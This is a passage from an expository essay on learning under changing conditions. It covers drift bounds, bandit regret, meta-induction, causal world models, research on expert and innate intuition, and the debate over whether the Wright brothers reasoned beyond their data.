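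Choosing the window by this formula requires knowing Δ, which people rarely do. Mazzetto and Upfal devised an algorithm that chooses a window without estimating the drift. It starts with the latest record and keeps doubling the window. At each step it compares the results from the latest r records with those from the latest 2r. If the two differ by more than noise would explain, the older half must come from different conditions, so the algorithm stops. They proved that the resulting error is within a constant factor of what the best window guarantees.

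However, this guarantee covers conditions at the time of the latest record. It applies to the next case only if the next change is small. No choice of window can help with an abrupt change that happens tomorrow, because no record yet reflects it.

Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, refine the trade-off by giving each past period its own weight instead of cutting the record off at one point. They show that pooling everything is best when noise is the main problem. When change between periods is the main problem, the best choice is close to using only the latest period, or to weights that fade with age, depending on how the change carries over from one period to the next. Their method beat standard weightings at predicting stock market volatility and the length of New York taxi rides. It requires the similarity between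 two periods to depend only on the time between them, so conditions can change, but the statistical pattern of change has to stay the same.

Computing time sets another limit. If every outcome agrees exactly with some rule in the set, the best possible error grows as Δ^(1/2), not Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001 and ignoring constants, that is 0.03 instead of 0.10. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, studied rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, in data where each outcome has some chance, below one half, of being recorded wrongly. They proved that the data still contain enough information to reach the square-root rate, but their fast algorithm reaches only the cube-root rate. They also give evidence, based on an unproven conjecture about a broad class of algorithms, that no fast algorithm can do better. If the conjecture is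 right, data from a drifting world can contain information that no learner could extract in a realistic computing time.

Drift also makes it harder for a forecaster to know how well it is doing. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) studies the average loss of a sequence of rules, each tested under the conditions one step after it was fitted. If C is the total drift allowed over T rounds, in the worst case no method can estimate that average with an error below the order of 1/√T or C/T, whichever is larger. Over 10,000 rounds, the drift term, C/T, is the larger one once C exceeds about 100. If C grows in proportion to T, adding rounds does not reduce that term.

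### Regret when the total change is limited

Lenders learn only about the loans they approve, and doctors mostly learn about the treatments they choose. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) studied the standard model of this situation. A gambler repeatedly picks one of K slot machines and sees only what that machine pays. The machines' average payouts change over time. An imaginary oracle always picks the machine with the highest average payout at that moment, and the gambler's regret is the oracle's expected total payout minus the gambler's.

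To measure the change, one takes the largest movement in any machine's average payout at each step and adds these up over all T rounds. If the total is at most V, the best regret that any strategy can guarantee is of order

(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

apart from a factor that depends logarithmically on K. Dividing by T gives a regret per round of (KV/T)^(1/3). This is the cube root of the drift trade-off again, since V/T is the average change per round. With two machines, V = 4 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is about 930, or 0.09 per round, ignoring constants. Over a million rounds with the same V it falls to 0.02 per round. But if V also rises a hundredfold, it stays at 0.09 however long the gambler plays.

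The proof describes a case where the gambler cannot do better. The rounds come in batches, and at the start of each batch one machine, chosen at random, becomes slightly better than the others. Its advantage is so small that the gambler cannot reliably identify it before the batch ends, and nothing learned in one batch helps with the next.

This theorem holds even if every condition changes, gradually or all at once, as long as the total amount of change grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

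### Guarantees that hold for every sequence

Other results put no limit on the world at all. Besbes and colleagues trace them to work in game theory by David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s. Take N forecasting strategies, which may be programs, rules of thumb or people, and score each probability forecast by its squared error, which lies between 0 and 1. Give every strategy a weight of 1. After each round, multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, so that strategies with bad forecasts lose influence. The combined forecast is the weighted average. With a suitable η, its regret after T rounds compared with the best single strategy is at most

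√(T ln N / 2).

For ten strategies and 10,000 rounds this is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The proof keeps track of the sum of the weights. If L* is the best strategy's total loss, the sum is never below that strategy's own weight, e^(−ηL*). In a round where the combined forecast has loss ℓ, the new sum is at most the old sum times e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). The sum starts at N, so after T rounds, if the combined forecast's total loss is L,

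e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T), about 0.043 here, makes each term about 54. The argument does not depend on where the outcomes come from, so the guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome to do the most damage. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because it compares the forecaster only with the strategies on the list.

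That comparison can be weak. Suppose one of two strategies is certain and right for the first 5,000 rounds, then certain and wrong for the next 5,000, while the other does the opposite. Each loses 5,000 in total, so the guarantee allows the combined forecast to lose 5,059. A forecaster who switched from the first strategy to the second after round 5,000 would lose nothing. For this reason, Besbes and colleagues warn that low regret compared with one fixed choice does not guarantee good performance compared with an oracle that can switch.

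One remedy is to add to the list every strategy that starts with one of the two and switches to the other once, at any of the 10,000 rounds. This makes about 20,000 strategies, but the bound rises only to about 223 because it depends on the logarithm of N. A structural break at an unknown date therefore does little harm, provided that the list already contains something that will work after it.

These results also suggest a procedure for a hospital that cannot decide whether to trust its doctors or its program. If it weights the two by their records over 1,000 patients, its total loss will exceed that of the better one by at most 19. The hospital need not know in advance which is better or whether conditions will change, but it needs forecasts from both for every patient and outcomes to score them by. These arrangements and the list of strategies must stay constant.

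### Schurz's answer to Hume

Gerhard Schurz uses guarantees of this kind to answer Hume's claim that no demonstration can support learning from experience. The regret guarantee is a demonstration, and it holds for any sequence of events. Schurz uses the term "meta-induction" for weighting strategies by their past success, and his argument has two steps.

1. In every possible world, someone who uses meta-induction will in the long run do about as well as the best strategy available to them. The reason for using it is therefore mathematical and does not rest on experience.
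2. So far, strategies that learn from experience have predicted better than their rivals, such as soothsaying. Meta-induction therefore favours them now. It is not circular to rely on this record, because the first step has already justified relying on records.

Meta-induction improves on Reichenbach's bet because it does not need frequencies to converge, and its maximum regret is known for any number of rounds.

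Critics object that matching the best available strategy is no help when all the strategies are bad. If the best of ten strategies loses 4,900 over 10,000 rounds, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 5,007. Someone who gave a probability of 50% every time would lose only 2,500. Adding that person to the list would lower the limit in this example, but would not produce a good forecast. If every doctor and program in the hospital learned from the old disease, the best weighting of them may still be wrong about the new one. The guarantee is also weak over short runs. For twenty elections and ten strategies, it allows a regret of nearly 5 out of a possible 20. It also applies only to the total over all rounds, not to the next forecast.

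Schurz claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the available options, not that it will succeed. His argument for this limited claim seems sound, and it provides a reason for learning from experience that Hume did not consider, but it gives no reason to expect any particular forecast about a changed world to be right.

### Causes and interventions

Some relations survive changes that destroy others, and knowing what causes what makes it possible to tell which ones will.

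Suppose that air pressure is low on 30% of days and that a barometer reads low on exactly those days. Storms occur on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. Someone who sees only the barometer will learn, correctly, that a low reading means an 80% chance of a storm. Then children start playing with the needle, and the reading no longer depends on the pressure. Storms now occur on only 31% of days with a low reading (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%). Someone who had learned from the pressure could still predict an 80% chance of a storm on low-pressure days.

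A causal model has one factor for each variable, which gives its chances once its direct causes are known:

P(pressure, reading, storm) = P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

An intervention on one variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others unchanged. The children replaced the middle factor, so the last one did not change. The link between reading and storm came from combining all three factors, so it changed when one of them did. Similarly, in the clinic's influenza example, the change of season altered the chance of influenza given fever but not the chance of fever given influenza.

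A relation thus continues to hold if the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same, whatever else in the system changes. If a warmer climate changed how often low pressure brings storms, the pressure rule would fail too.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent can cope with a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned about causes. In their setting, an agent observes some facts, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Someone may intervene on any variable, for example by fixing its value, shifting it by a constant, or doing either with a given probability. The agent knows what the intervention is but cannot retrain. If its expected payoff stays within a small margin of the best possible after every such intervention, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that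 affects the payoff. When the margin is small, the model's errors shrink in proportion to it, and for a perfect agent the model is exact. The theorem holds except in some finely balanced special cases.

To see how the reconstruction works, suppose a sailor cancels a trip whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 50%. On a low-pressure day the sailor puts that chance at 80%, but we don't know this figure. We tell the sailor that any storm will be prevented with probability q, which lowers the chance to 80% × (1 − q). The sailor keeps cancelling until q reaches 37.5% and then sails. From that switching point and the 50% threshold, we can calculate the sailor's original estimate as 50% / (1 − 0.375) = 80%. Richens and Everitt do the same for every variable by mixing interventions in different proportions and finding where the decision changes. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an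 approximately correct causal model can find good decisions under such interventions.

The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on them to relearn which signs matter, and so must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical program needs the same knowledge to do equally well. This partly supports Felin and Holweg, since competence across many changes does require something like a theory. But people need one too, and the theorem does not imply that a program cannot acquire one.

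Explaining where the causal model could come from is harder. Richens and Everitt note that records of two variables under one set of conditions are generally not enough to determine which causes the other. A learner, whether a program or a person reading old charts, needs interventions, records from different conditions or further assumptions.

The theorem has limits that matter for real changes. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need only part of the model. The proof does not cover agents whose decisions affect their surroundings, such as a trader whose orders move the price, although Richens and Everitt expect it could be extended to them. The proof also takes the list of variables as given. An unforeseen disease would add a variable, and even a perfect model of the old diseases might contain no information about it.

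### Prospective learning

Learning theory usually ignores the date of a record, which can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose a coin comes up heads 20% of the time on odd tosses and 80% on even ones. Over a long record, half the tosses are heads, so a learner that has to make the same prediction every time will be wrong half the time. A learner that predicts tails on odd tosses and heads on even ones will be wrong only 20% of the time, the lowest error rate possible. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Prospective Learning* that, for such processes, the usual method of choosing the single rule with the fewest past errors may never do better than chance.

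Their alternative chooses a sequence of rules, one for each future time, by giving the program the time as an extra input. They tested it on a task in which the correct labels reversed every 20 steps, the same reversal that made λ equal to 1 and the first bound uninformative. The method's error fell towards zero because the relation between input, time and label stayed the same. Three standard methods that ignored the time did far worse. One of them kept adjusting to the most recent data, so it adapted after each reversal, but the researchers scored each rule on all later data, including the reversals still to come.

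The theorem behind the method has two main conditions. First, the sequences of rules that the learner considers must include some that come close to the best possible. Second, a sequence's past losses must become a reliable guide to its long-run losses. The pattern by which things change must therefore stay constant, as in the work of Jeong and colleagues. The second condition is close to the assumption that Hume said nobody could prove.

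Whether past learning helps can depend on how far ahead one is predicting. In another of their examples, a process with two states stays in its current state 10% of the time and otherwise switches. Someone who knows the present state and always makes the best guess will be wrong 10% of the time about the next step, 18% about the step after that and 45% about the tenth. No learner can beat chance over an unlimited future.

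The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, conjectured that some sequences of tasks can be learned only in this forward-looking way. De Silva and colleagues' theorem supports a version of this conjecture, because on some processes their method approaches the lowest possible error and the method that ignores time does not. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) extends the approach to decision trees and foraging. In foraging, early results were competitive with reinforcement learning, the usual method of learning by trial and error.

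A learner that uses the date can also represent "grue", so its predictions about emeralds in 2030 still depend on its inductive bias. The theorem guarantees good predictions only after enough time has passed, and if a process changes abruptly once, that point may come after the change.

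## Evidence on where human intuition comes from

The reply to the objection depends on the factual premise that people's hunches come from past experience. Some psychologists have tested this by studying experts, whose hunches are good enough to need explaining. Others have studied newborn babies and newly hatched chicks, because they have had almost no time to learn.

### Chess masters and stored patterns

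In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what makes a chess master better than a weaker player. Good moves occurred to masters sooner, though they did not consider more moves or look further ahead. They could also rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

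Chase and Simon argued that short-term memory holds only about five items, so a chess master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in familiar groups of four or five, which they called chunks. A beginner has to remember the pieces one by one. They estimated that a master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 such patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire.

The master was not simply remembering whole games. In another test, he recognised four of nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, but rebuilt those four only slightly more accurately than the other five (83% of pieces correct against 79%). Stored patterns therefore help with new cases of a familiar kind, here positions that a player has never seen but that contain familiar parts.

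Three players are a very small sample, and the result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest group recalled random boards better than the weakest. If skill made no difference, the probability of 12 or more such results would be 14/2¹³, or 0.17%. The advantage was small, though. Players rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which is based on game results, recalled about five more pieces from real positions but only one more from random positions.

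Gobet and Simon attribute the remaining advantage to familiar groups of pieces that sometimes appear on random boards by chance. Someone who knows more groups is more likely to spot one. A computer simulation that had learned such groups from real games behaved in the same way. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found similar results outside chess, including in music and computer programming. Experts did better than novices on scrambled material in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers had probably left unpublished.

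The correction strengthens the case for stored patterns, because theories in which experts rely on the overall meaning of a position do not predict any advantage on a meaningless board. It also shows how much of the skill depends on the distribution of positions, since about four fifths of the master's advantage disappears when the pieces are no longer arranged as they are in real games.

### Intuition as recognition

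Remembering a position is different from judging it, but Herbert Simon, who co-wrote the chess study, connected the two with a definition of intuition that Kahneman and Klein both accept. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. Intuition, in Simon's words, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A nurse who senses that a baby is ill recognises it the way anyone recognises that a friend is tired. Few people could list the signs of tiredness in a friend's face, and the nurse may be just as unable to list the signs of illness.

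Simon also showed that programs can work this way, using rules of the form "if these cues are present, take this action". If he was right about skilled intuition, a machine could in principle reproduce all of it. But a definition cannot prove that every hunch comes from experience, because it would exclude any hunch that came from another source.

Interviews with nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns offer more direct evidence. The nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter asked them about particular babies and identified the signs they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses could hardly have learned these signs from textbooks or from treating adults, so they probably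 learned them from the babies.

The best-known account of expert intuition comes from a study of firefighters. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) draws on interviews about difficult incidents with 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience. The researchers examined 156 points at which a commander could have chosen differently. Commanders showed signs of comparing two options at fewer than 12% of these points. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and the usual response to it. The commanders at first told the researchers that they had never made any decisions and simply followed procedures, according to an account published by the USDA Forest Service.

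From these interviews, Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as typical of some kind. This brings to mind what to watch for, what should happen next and a usual course of action.
2. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that action in this particular place.
3. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it runs into a problem, the commander changes it or moves on to the next most likely option.
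4. The commander compares what happens with what should have happened, and reassesses the situation if the two do not match.

One rescue shows how much the second step can add. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign on an overpass. The commander first thought of a standard harness, but it fastened from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. The standard strap had the same fault. He then thought of the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. He had never used one this way, but he chose it within a minute of arriving.

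The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it and fell, fortunately into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander later realised he could have tied a rope to her wrists. He had not thought of this because fire crews no longer saw ropes as important rescue tools.

The commander could not have got the idea of using the ladder belt from recognition alone, because none of his past rescues had involved it. He worked it out from what he knew about belts, buckles and bodies, which is closer to using a causal model than to matching a pattern. That knowledge also came from experience, and it proved inadequate when he overlooked the size of the belt. The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than "people repeat what worked before", because people can combine what they have learned into actions they have never seen anyone take.

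Klein and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of how commanders believe they decide, but weaker evidence that they decide well. The commanders described their thinking from memory, sometimes long afterwards, and the researchers did not test whether other decisions would have turned out better.

### Expectations that follow experience

Most intuitions belong to people who are not experts. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates for quick guesses about ordinary quantities. For example, if a film has taken $40 million so far, how much will it take in total? If a man is 39, how long will he live? The researchers then compared the guesses with the best possible predictions from public records. For a quantity that has reached t so far, Bayes' theorem gives

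P(total | t) ∝ P(total) × 1/total, for totals of at least t.

The first factor is how common each total is. The second is the chance of looking at point t, if every point is equally likely. The best guess is the median of the resulting distribution, and it depends on t differently for different quantities.

| Quantity | What the records look like | Best guess of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Human life span | Most values lie near 75 years | About 75 for a young man, slightly above his present age for a very old one |
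| A film's takings | Many small totals and a few enormous ones | 1.5 times the amount so far |
| A pharaoh's reign | Many short reigns and a few long ones | The years so far plus about 6.5 |

For life spans, film takings, film lengths, the lengths of poems and the terms of US representatives, the students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the best predictions. No single rule of thumb could have produced all these guesses. Multiplying by 1.5 works for films, but it would give a ten-year-old girl a life span of only 15 years.

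The students did worse on pharaohs' reigns, about which they knew little. They were right to add a roughly constant number of years, but the number was too high. Another group of students thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, when the true figure is nearer 16. Someone who believes the 30-year figure should add about 12 years rather than 6.5, and the first group's guesses were close to this. The error fits the idea that people predict from their past information, even when it is wrong.

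However, each dot on the researchers' graphs was a median over many students. *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?* (Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, 2008) showed that the group could predict this well even if each student remembered only two examples of the quantity, because individual errors largely cancel. Marcus and Davis (2013) doubt the wider claim that human minds are close to optimal, partly because researchers have some freedom in choosing which tasks and models to report. Neither criticism undermines the premise. Someone who predicts from two remembered films is still predicting from experience, though from much less of it than a program trained on 5,000.

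Experience can change even expectations that people do not know they have. A flat picture of a shaded disc can look like a bump or a dent. *Where is the light?* explains that what people see depends on where they assume the light comes from, which is usually above. In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) let people see and touch shapes whose shading fitted a different light direction. The direction people assumed then shifted towards the new one, and the shift carried over to a different task, so they had not merely memorised the shapes. In a review of such studies, Seriès and Seitz list the speed at which people's expectations change as an open question.

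Longer experience seems to have effects of the same kind on financial decisions. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Malmendier and Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. For each person, they calculated a weighted average of stock market returns since birth, with a weight for the return k years ago proportional to

(age − k)^λ.

If λ is above zero, recent years count for more. λ was estimated from the choices people made. People who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares and more pessimistic about future returns, even compared with people of other ages in the same year. One crash affects the young more because last year's return has more weight when a person has lived through fewer years. With λ = 1, that weight is 2/age, or 6.7% for someone aged 30 and 3.3% for someone aged 60.

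Everyone in these surveys could have looked up the returns from before they were born, but they seem to have given much more weight to the years they had lived through. That is a poor use of the evidence if earlier decades are just as informative. A program fitted to the whole published record would not have this fault. People could not be assigned to good or bad decades at random, but the study suggests that experience shapes their hunches even where it gives them little skill.

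### Expectations present at birth

The opposing evidence comes from animals with almost no experience. Researchers can hatch chicks in the dark and control everything they see afterwards, which nobody can do with children. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) showed newly hatched chicks patterns of moving dots. The chicks preferred dots that moved like the joints of a walking animal, although they had never seen an animal walk. They did not distinguish a hen from a cat, so the preference they inherited was fairly crude.

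Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) raised chicks with a single object, which they came to treat as a companion, and kept them from seeing one thing hide another. When the object went out of sight and the chicks had to choose between two screens, they tended to go to the only one large enough to hide it.

Hershberger (1970) tested the assumption that light comes from above by raising chickens in cages lit from below. Everything the birds had seen should have taught them that light comes from below, but they still responded to shaded shapes as if it came from above. Human vision may differ, but this result is compatible with that of Adams and colleagues, because an animal may be born with an assumption that experience can later adjust. In machine learning, such an assumption would be called an inductive bias.

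Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played human newborns, about two days old, sounds in groups of a fixed number, such as four or twelve. The babies then looked longer at pictures containing the same number of objects. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who worked on that study, argues that people are born with several systems of "core knowledge". In a 2007 article, she and Katherine Kinzler list systems for objects, agents, number and geometry, and possibly one for social partners. The object system includes the expectations that objects hold together, follow continuous paths and affect each other only by contact.

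If Spelke is right, some human expectations do not come from anything the individual has seen, and the premise is false as a claim about a single lifetime. However, expectations that look inborn may sometimes be learned quickly. When a moving rod passes behind a block so that only its ends are visible, four-month-old babies respond as if it were one rod, but in experiments by Alan Slater and colleagues, newborns responded as if it were two pieces. In a comparison of newborn chicks with neural networks, networks trained on images from a chick's cage developed similar skills at recognising objects.

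The social evidence has weakened recently. In a well-known 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all of them then reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 567 babies in 37 laboratories, and 49% chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. They used films instead of a live show, which may have affected the result. Until someone tests whether it did, the experiment is a poor basis for claiming that babies are born with a moral sense, one of the possibilities that Abraham left open.

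### Does natural selection count as experience?

Defenders of the premise can reply that inborn expectations also come from the past, as the earlier discussion of Quine suggested. Light has come from the sky for as long as animals have had eyes, and animals that expected otherwise would have misread slopes and hollows.

Natural selection explains both why inborn expectations usually suit the world and where they fail. A pilot flying through cloud can mistake acceleration for a climb, because the balance organs in the ear evolved in animals that never had to tell the two apart for long. Pilots learn to trust their instruments instead. An inborn expectation can be out of date in the same way as a trained one.

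But selection, unlike training, favours traits that lead to more offspring, not traits that make predictions more accurate. Suppose that the effort of running from a rustle in the grass does an animal 1 unit of harm, while staying when there is a predator does it 100. Running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator exceeds 1%. An animal that runs when the chance is 2% is right to run, even though there will be no predator 98 times in 100. Evolution can therefore leave animals with fears that are useful but poor as predictions. It also produces no record of each ancestor's life, so nobody can reweight those lives as the clinic could reweight its old charts.

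The larger difficulty is the word "experience". If it covers any process by which the past has shaped a judgement, it also covers a program whose rules an engineer wrote by hand, since the engineer had a past. The distinction between learned systems and other programs then disappears. No counterexample is possible either, because every judge, human or mechanical, has a history. The claim that all judgement comes from experience would be true, but we could no longer infer anything from it about how people will cope with a new disease or a crash.

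It also would not put people and machines on an equal footing. If a doctor and a program have studied the same ten years of charts, but the doctor also has the results of several hundred million years of natural selection, they have not learned from the same past. How well each can judge a changed future depends on which regularities each has absorbed and whether those regularities still hold.

### When an intuition deserves trust

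An intuition that comes from experience can still be unreliable. Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for reliable intuition. The first is a stable relation between cues and outcomes, though the cues need not predict the outcome with certainty. Poker meets this condition because a good player reliably finds favourable bets, even while losing many hands. The second is an opportunity to learn the cues, which requires long practice with quick, clear feedback.

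The conditions fit a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, clinical psychologists and people who select staff did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills and poor at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most expertise is divided this way. They also cite Tetlock's finding that political experts did no better at long-range forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers.

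Feedback can also teach people the wrong lesson, and the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue and was usually right, but he was spreading the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

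The physician had plenty of practice, and his feedback seemed to confirm his skill. A program fitted to the ward's records would have learned the same false lesson, since the patients he picked did develop typhoid. Its predictions would have been accurate until he began washing his hands. More data from the same ward would not have helped him or the program, because none of it would have shown what happened when he predicted typhoid without touching the patient's tongue.

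The physician's confidence is no guide either. Kahneman and Klein argue that people cannot tell whether their own intuition comes from skill or from a rule of thumb, because both kinds simply come to mind. Confidence depends largely on how coherent the available information is, and weak information can be very coherent. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could foresee how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted, which he called the illusion of validity.

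A simple puzzle produces the same misplaced confidence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at less selective universities. The mistake doesn't require experience of bats and balls. It comes from accepting a plausible answer without checking it, so the claim that intuition is stored experience explains this case poorly.

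People who have learned the right cues from experience may still apply them inconsistently. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, apparently because they always gave the same answer to the same scores. Part of what the clinicians had learned was therefore easy to put into a formula. However, Kahneman and Klein concede part of the original objection by recommending formulas only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete.

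### Recognising that something is wrong

Kahneman and Klein base their claim that real expertise includes recognising anomalies partly on accounts of physicians who realise that a case fits no category they know and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The chess master in the memory experiment complained that some of the positions looked "unreasonable". At a plastics factory fire, a commander in Klein's study aimed his hoses at what he took to be the source. If he was right, the smoke should have begun to turn white within a minute. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was deeper inside the building and changed his plan.

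This ability also comes from the past, since only someone who knows how smoke normally behaves can notice when it behaves oddly. Old learning can therefore remain useful after the rules have changed. From experience, the commander could tell that his first judgement was wrong, though not where the fire was. Kahneman and Klein see no conflict between this ability and the unreliability of confidence. Experts compare the smoke with a pattern they have learned, but they have no similar pattern for telling their good hunches from bad ones.

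People can notice an anomaly only if something looks or behaves differently. When the new disease reached the clinic with the same symptoms as the old one, a doctor would have had nothing to notice until patients failed to recover as expected. Firefighters face a similar problem in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, which Kahneman and Klein give as a case where experienced people have had no chance to learn the relevant cues. Their evidence for skill at noticing anomalies consists mostly of descriptions of good practitioners, which leave out the anomalies that nobody noticed. Programs can also check for anomalies, as the algorithm that compares recent records with older ones does, but only in the quantities they record.

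Kahneman and Klein want people to supervise algorithms and watch for relevant changes in the environment. They warn that this is difficult because operators tend to become passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. An expert who would notice an anomaly when making a decision may therefore miss it when checking an algorithm's decision.

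## Cases in which people or machines went beyond the data

The fire commander who distrusted the smoke was comparing it with smoke he had seen before. Felin and Holweg argue that people can go further, by believing things that no past observation supports, working out how to make them true, and so producing new evidence. If machines cannot do this, people have an advantage over them in an unfamiliar future, even if the machines are given more data.

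### The argument from flight

Felin and Holweg's main example is the aeroplane that the Wright brothers flew in 1903. They argue that the evidence before then was heavily against it. Inventors had tried and failed for centuries. The scientist Joseph LeConte observed in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and that the largest flying birds rose with difficulty. The physicist Lord Kelvin called heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died in a flying accident in 1896, and Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in front of large audiences weeks before the Wrights succeeded. Also in 1903, the New York Times estimated that mathematicians and mechanics would need between one million and ten million years to succeed.

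The Wrights carried on, dividing the task into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and experimenting on each. For lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured how wings of different shapes performed at different angles. They also studied birds, as LeConte had, but looked at how birds positioned their wings in a turn rather than at their weight. Felin and Holweg attribute this difference to theory. Someone who already believed flight was possible and was asking how it worked had a reason to watch the wings.

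In their column in Communications of the ACM, Felin and Mari Sako call this "counter-to-data" reasoning and add the example of Airbnb. Investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea that travellers would pay to stay in strangers' homes. The founders reasoned that it would work if they could match guests with hosts and get strangers to trust each other, and they tried ways to do this, such as ratings.

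The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A learned system believes a claim only as strongly as its data support it.
2. When a decision depends on something that has never happened, the existing data are missing or misleading.
3. People can hold a belief that goes beyond the data or against them, and can reason about what would cause it to come true.
4. This reasoning tells them which experiments to run, and the experiments produce new data.
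5. Learned systems cannot reason or experiment in this way.
6. Therefore people have an advantage in such decisions.

To support their claims about machines, Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Its output would reject Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun, because nearly all its training texts put the earth at the centre. It would be more likely to produce text supporting the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular among educated people. They think such a model's only measure of truth is how often a claim appears in its data. The column also relies on the letter puzzles and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus.

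But most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answers as the imaginary model. Brahe had excellent observations of the sky and still published astrology. LeConte's and Kelvin's theories led them to the wrong answer about flight. The examples compare a typical machine with an exceptional person, so they show differences among people at least as clearly as differences between people and machines.

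### What the Wright brothers started from

The evidence against flight was also weaker than Felin and Holweg suggest. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before the one that killed him, so fixed wings could carry a person. In 1896 an uncrewed, steam-powered model of Langley's flew more than half a mile. By 1899 a careful reader of the record could have concluded that wings could lift a person and that an engine could drive a winged machine through the air. The remaining problems were combining the two and controlling the result. LeConte's birds were poor evidence about whether this could be done, because birds depend on muscle.

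The Wright brothers read the existing evidence carefully. They asked the Smithsonian Institution for details of earlier attempts, studied Lilienthal's data, and chose Kitty Hawk as a test site after asking the US Weather Bureau about winds. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School makes this point in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate that includes several replies to Felin and Holweg. He argues that the brothers built on 30 years of aviation research and failure.

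Their work on lift shows what they inherited and what they added. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C,

where C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The usual value of k, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour, was 0.005, a figure from the eighteenth century. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C = 0.5, the formula predicts 290 pounds of lift. The Wrights' glider of 1901 produced much less lift than they had calculated. From their own trials, they worked out that k was about 0.0033, which reduces the prediction to 191 pounds. Lilienthal's values of C came from one wing shape, so they used the wind tunnel to measure many others.

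Felin and Holweg are right that these experiments were important. Other researchers had published different values of k, and the brothers could not have learned which to trust by reading more of the old literature. But the brothers took the data seriously, relying on the old figures until their own results disagreed and then taking new measurements.

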